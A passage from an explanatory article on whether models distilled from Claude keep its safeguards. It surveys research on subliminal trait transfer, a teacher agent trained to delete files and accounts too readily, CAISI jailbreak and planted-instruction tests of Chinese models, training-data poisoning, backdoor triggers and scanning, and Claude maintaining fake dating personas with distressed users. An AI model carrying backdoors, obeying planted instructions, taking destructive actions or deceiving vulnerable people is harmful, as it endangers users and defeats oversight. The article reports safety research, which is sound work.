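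Anthropic is therefore right that a lab can't count on getting Claude's safeguards by copying its answers. Anthropic's February wording, that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" those safeguards, fits the evidence better than the claim that they "do not transfer". Neither claim is enough to judge whether a particular model is safe, because the lab may have added safeguards of its own.

### Subliminal learning

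A teacher model can also pass on a trait that never appears in its text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. The copy often came to prefer the same animal. A tendency towards harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had the same base model.

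A very simple model shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a model's output for an input $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is its list of weights. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and the teacher is at $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

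$$\Delta = \eta\,(\delta \cdot x)\,x \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,(\delta \cdot x)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and usually moves it closer, even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for real neural networks. The argument doesn't apply to Claude and Kimi, because a weight in one has no matching weight in the other.

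van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and added politicians, actors and chess moves. A Qwen model trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. When the lists came from a teacher told to love Trump, the figure was 78%. Reading the lists would hardly have warned anyone. In a related test with animals, a program trained to separate a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing.

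The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model. Even in Qwen, training on lists from teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name those animals.

Transfer also depends on the training method. All of these students were trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was usually strongest with an add-on of moderate size and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. After one round of training on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the conversation opened with the same introduction as in training, and in 12.9% when it had no introduction. The original model's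 rate was 8.9%.

Moonshot has enough chips to train all of a model's weights, so this kind of transfer may be a bigger problem for small developers. But Cloud and colleagues also found it when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what method the service uses. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper therefore claims a little more than they could test.

### Copying between model families

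Two later experiments suggest that some traits can pass between model families when the training data consists of ordinary work. Subliminal learning may therefore be a concern for a lab that distills Claude into its own model, even if the two don't share a base model.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach its goal in business scenarios. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal, and used each version's answers separately to train three smaller models with different base models. IBM's Granite avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios after training on the more cautious version's answers and in 28.1% after training on the other's. For Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with a different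 base, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%.

The transfer was selective. The students' willingness to answer openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's, so an evaluator who tested only refusals could have missed the difference. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and it almost disappeared in Granite.

Part of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap between Granite students by 59% and between Qwen students by 29%. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the gap. Training on people's preferences for safer answers made the students more careful, but those taught by the riskier model were still less careful than the others.

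In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama agent, the teacher, to delete files and accounts too readily. They then trained student agents on its records of safe tasks, after removing every record that mentioned deletion. A student with the same base model as the teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the base model itself. Some of the increase came from the records' terse style, since a student of a harmless teacher with the same style reached 6.9%.

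The evidence for transfer from Llama to Qwen is much weaker. The Qwen student averaged 25.5%, up from 16.2% before training, but its three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. Dang and colleagues also didn't train a student from a harmless teacher for that pair, so style might explain the difference.

So if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's ordinary coding answers, Kimi could have picked up some of Claude's attitude to risk. That might make Kimi safer, since a teacher model passed on its caution in Tang and Yen's experiment. But the student models in both experiments were small, their teachers had deliberately exaggerated traits, and both teams trained add-ons instead of all the weights. Nobody has shown the same effect in a model that then went through months of reinforcement learning.

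### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, reported on its tests of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with.

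CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. It held out longer against attacks designed specifically for it than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system). It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models and less often than the other Chinese models.

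Those other Chinese models came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. American agencies accuse all three labs of distilling American models, but their models behaved differently on the same tests. A user therefore can't infer much from the accusation about how easily someone can hijack a model or get it to help with dangerous biology.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive hacking. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given K3 its initial access, so the result shows real ability but does not show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

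CAISI's comparisons don't show whether distillation caused any of these weaknesses. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as customers get them, with the developers' separate filters, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. That is a sensible way to compare what users would run, but it doesn't show whether Claude itself is more cautious than GLM-5.2 or whether Anthropic's filters account for the difference. CAISI could find out fairly easily, because it already had versions of Claude and GPT without those filters for its tests of ability.

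The US government also has an interest in the results. The Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which suggests that it reports results that don't fit that message.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

A model can pass all of these tests and still contain a backdoor. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported planting backdoors in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They did this by adding documents to the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

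That matters to any lab that buys transcripts from resellers. If only one in 92,000 of Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges were poisoned, there would be 250 poisoned exchanges. However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the experiment didn't show that 250 would be enough to teach a subtler one to a model as large as Kimi K3.

A teacher's backdoor is less likely to pass to a student. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be more destructive when a certain phrase appeared, and its students did not inherit this behaviour, though the teacher had learned it only weakly. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri and colleagues argue that most backdoors fail to transfer because their triggers rarely occur in the text used for distillation, so the student is never trained on the hidden behaviour. When they built a trigger from common words, the backdoor survived distillation.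 A student is therefore most at risk when the teacher's developer planned for the model to be copied.

A developer's training may also produce unintended conditional behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried many politically sensitive phrases, so the effect in its worst example is probably larger than the typical effect.

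CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow Chinese political rules and that this training had unintentionally affected its coding. If so, R1's origin helps predict its behaviour because of who trained it and under what rules. Distillation from an American model would be unlikely to explain a coding problem related to Tibet.

### What access to the weights adds

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it as often as they like without the developer noticing. They also know which model is answering, which may be why CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. If they know which bad answer to look for, they can also calculate how likely the model is to give it. Someone using a paid interface would need about 10,000 attempts to see a one-in-10,000 answer once.

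*The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a way to search a model for backdoor triggers without knowing beforehand what the trigger is or what it does. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the researchers first get the model to repeat fragments of its training data. They then try pieces of that text as possible triggers and look for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities.

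This is an advantage of open weights, because customers of Claude or GPT can't run such a search. But the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed phrase. A backdoor that inserts a different small flaw into each program would be harder to find. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. Guessing triggers won't rule one out either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ triggers only three tokens long.

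### When to rely on tests and when to ask about origin

For common behaviour, testing the model is much more useful than knowing its history. A bank that wants to know whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in emails can test it on a few thousand such emails. The bank will learn more from the results than it could infer from a list of the models the agent was distilled from.

Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ random tests, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. A model that passes 30,000 tests could still fail about once in 10,000 requests, or 100 times a day in a service with a million daily requests. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't cover failures set off by a trigger that only an attacker knows.

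The House chairmen's warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences is therefore reasonable. Specific information about a model's origin can help evaluators find them. Someone who knows that a lab bought transcripts from resellers can look for poisoned data, and someone who knows that the developer had to follow political rules can test prompts about Tibet. Knowing only that a model was distilled from Claude is less helpful, because the model could have picked up useful reasoning, extra caution, a bad habit or almost nothing.

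A sensible company would use a model's origin to decide what to test and how much access to give it. It might keep an unfamiliar model away from payment systems even if the model passed every test.

The finding about 250 documents also applies to closed American models, since Anthropic and OpenAI train on huge amounts of web text too. They don't publish their training data, and their customers can't scan the weights for triggers. A good reputation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic reported that a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in practically every conversation Anthropic sampled, including some where its reasoning had identified the user as seriously ill or distressed.

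Anthropic could see those conversations and ban the accounts, which Z.ai can't do once someone has downloaded GLM-5.2. This is a safety advantage of hosted models, but it comes from the developer's continued monitoring and would apply equally to a Chinese model on a well-run service. Monitoring also protects the public from customers who misuse the model more than it protects customers from hidden faults in the model. To find those faults, Claude's customers depend on Anthropic's own tests and on outside evaluators such as CAISI, which Anthropic can give more access than it sells to customers.
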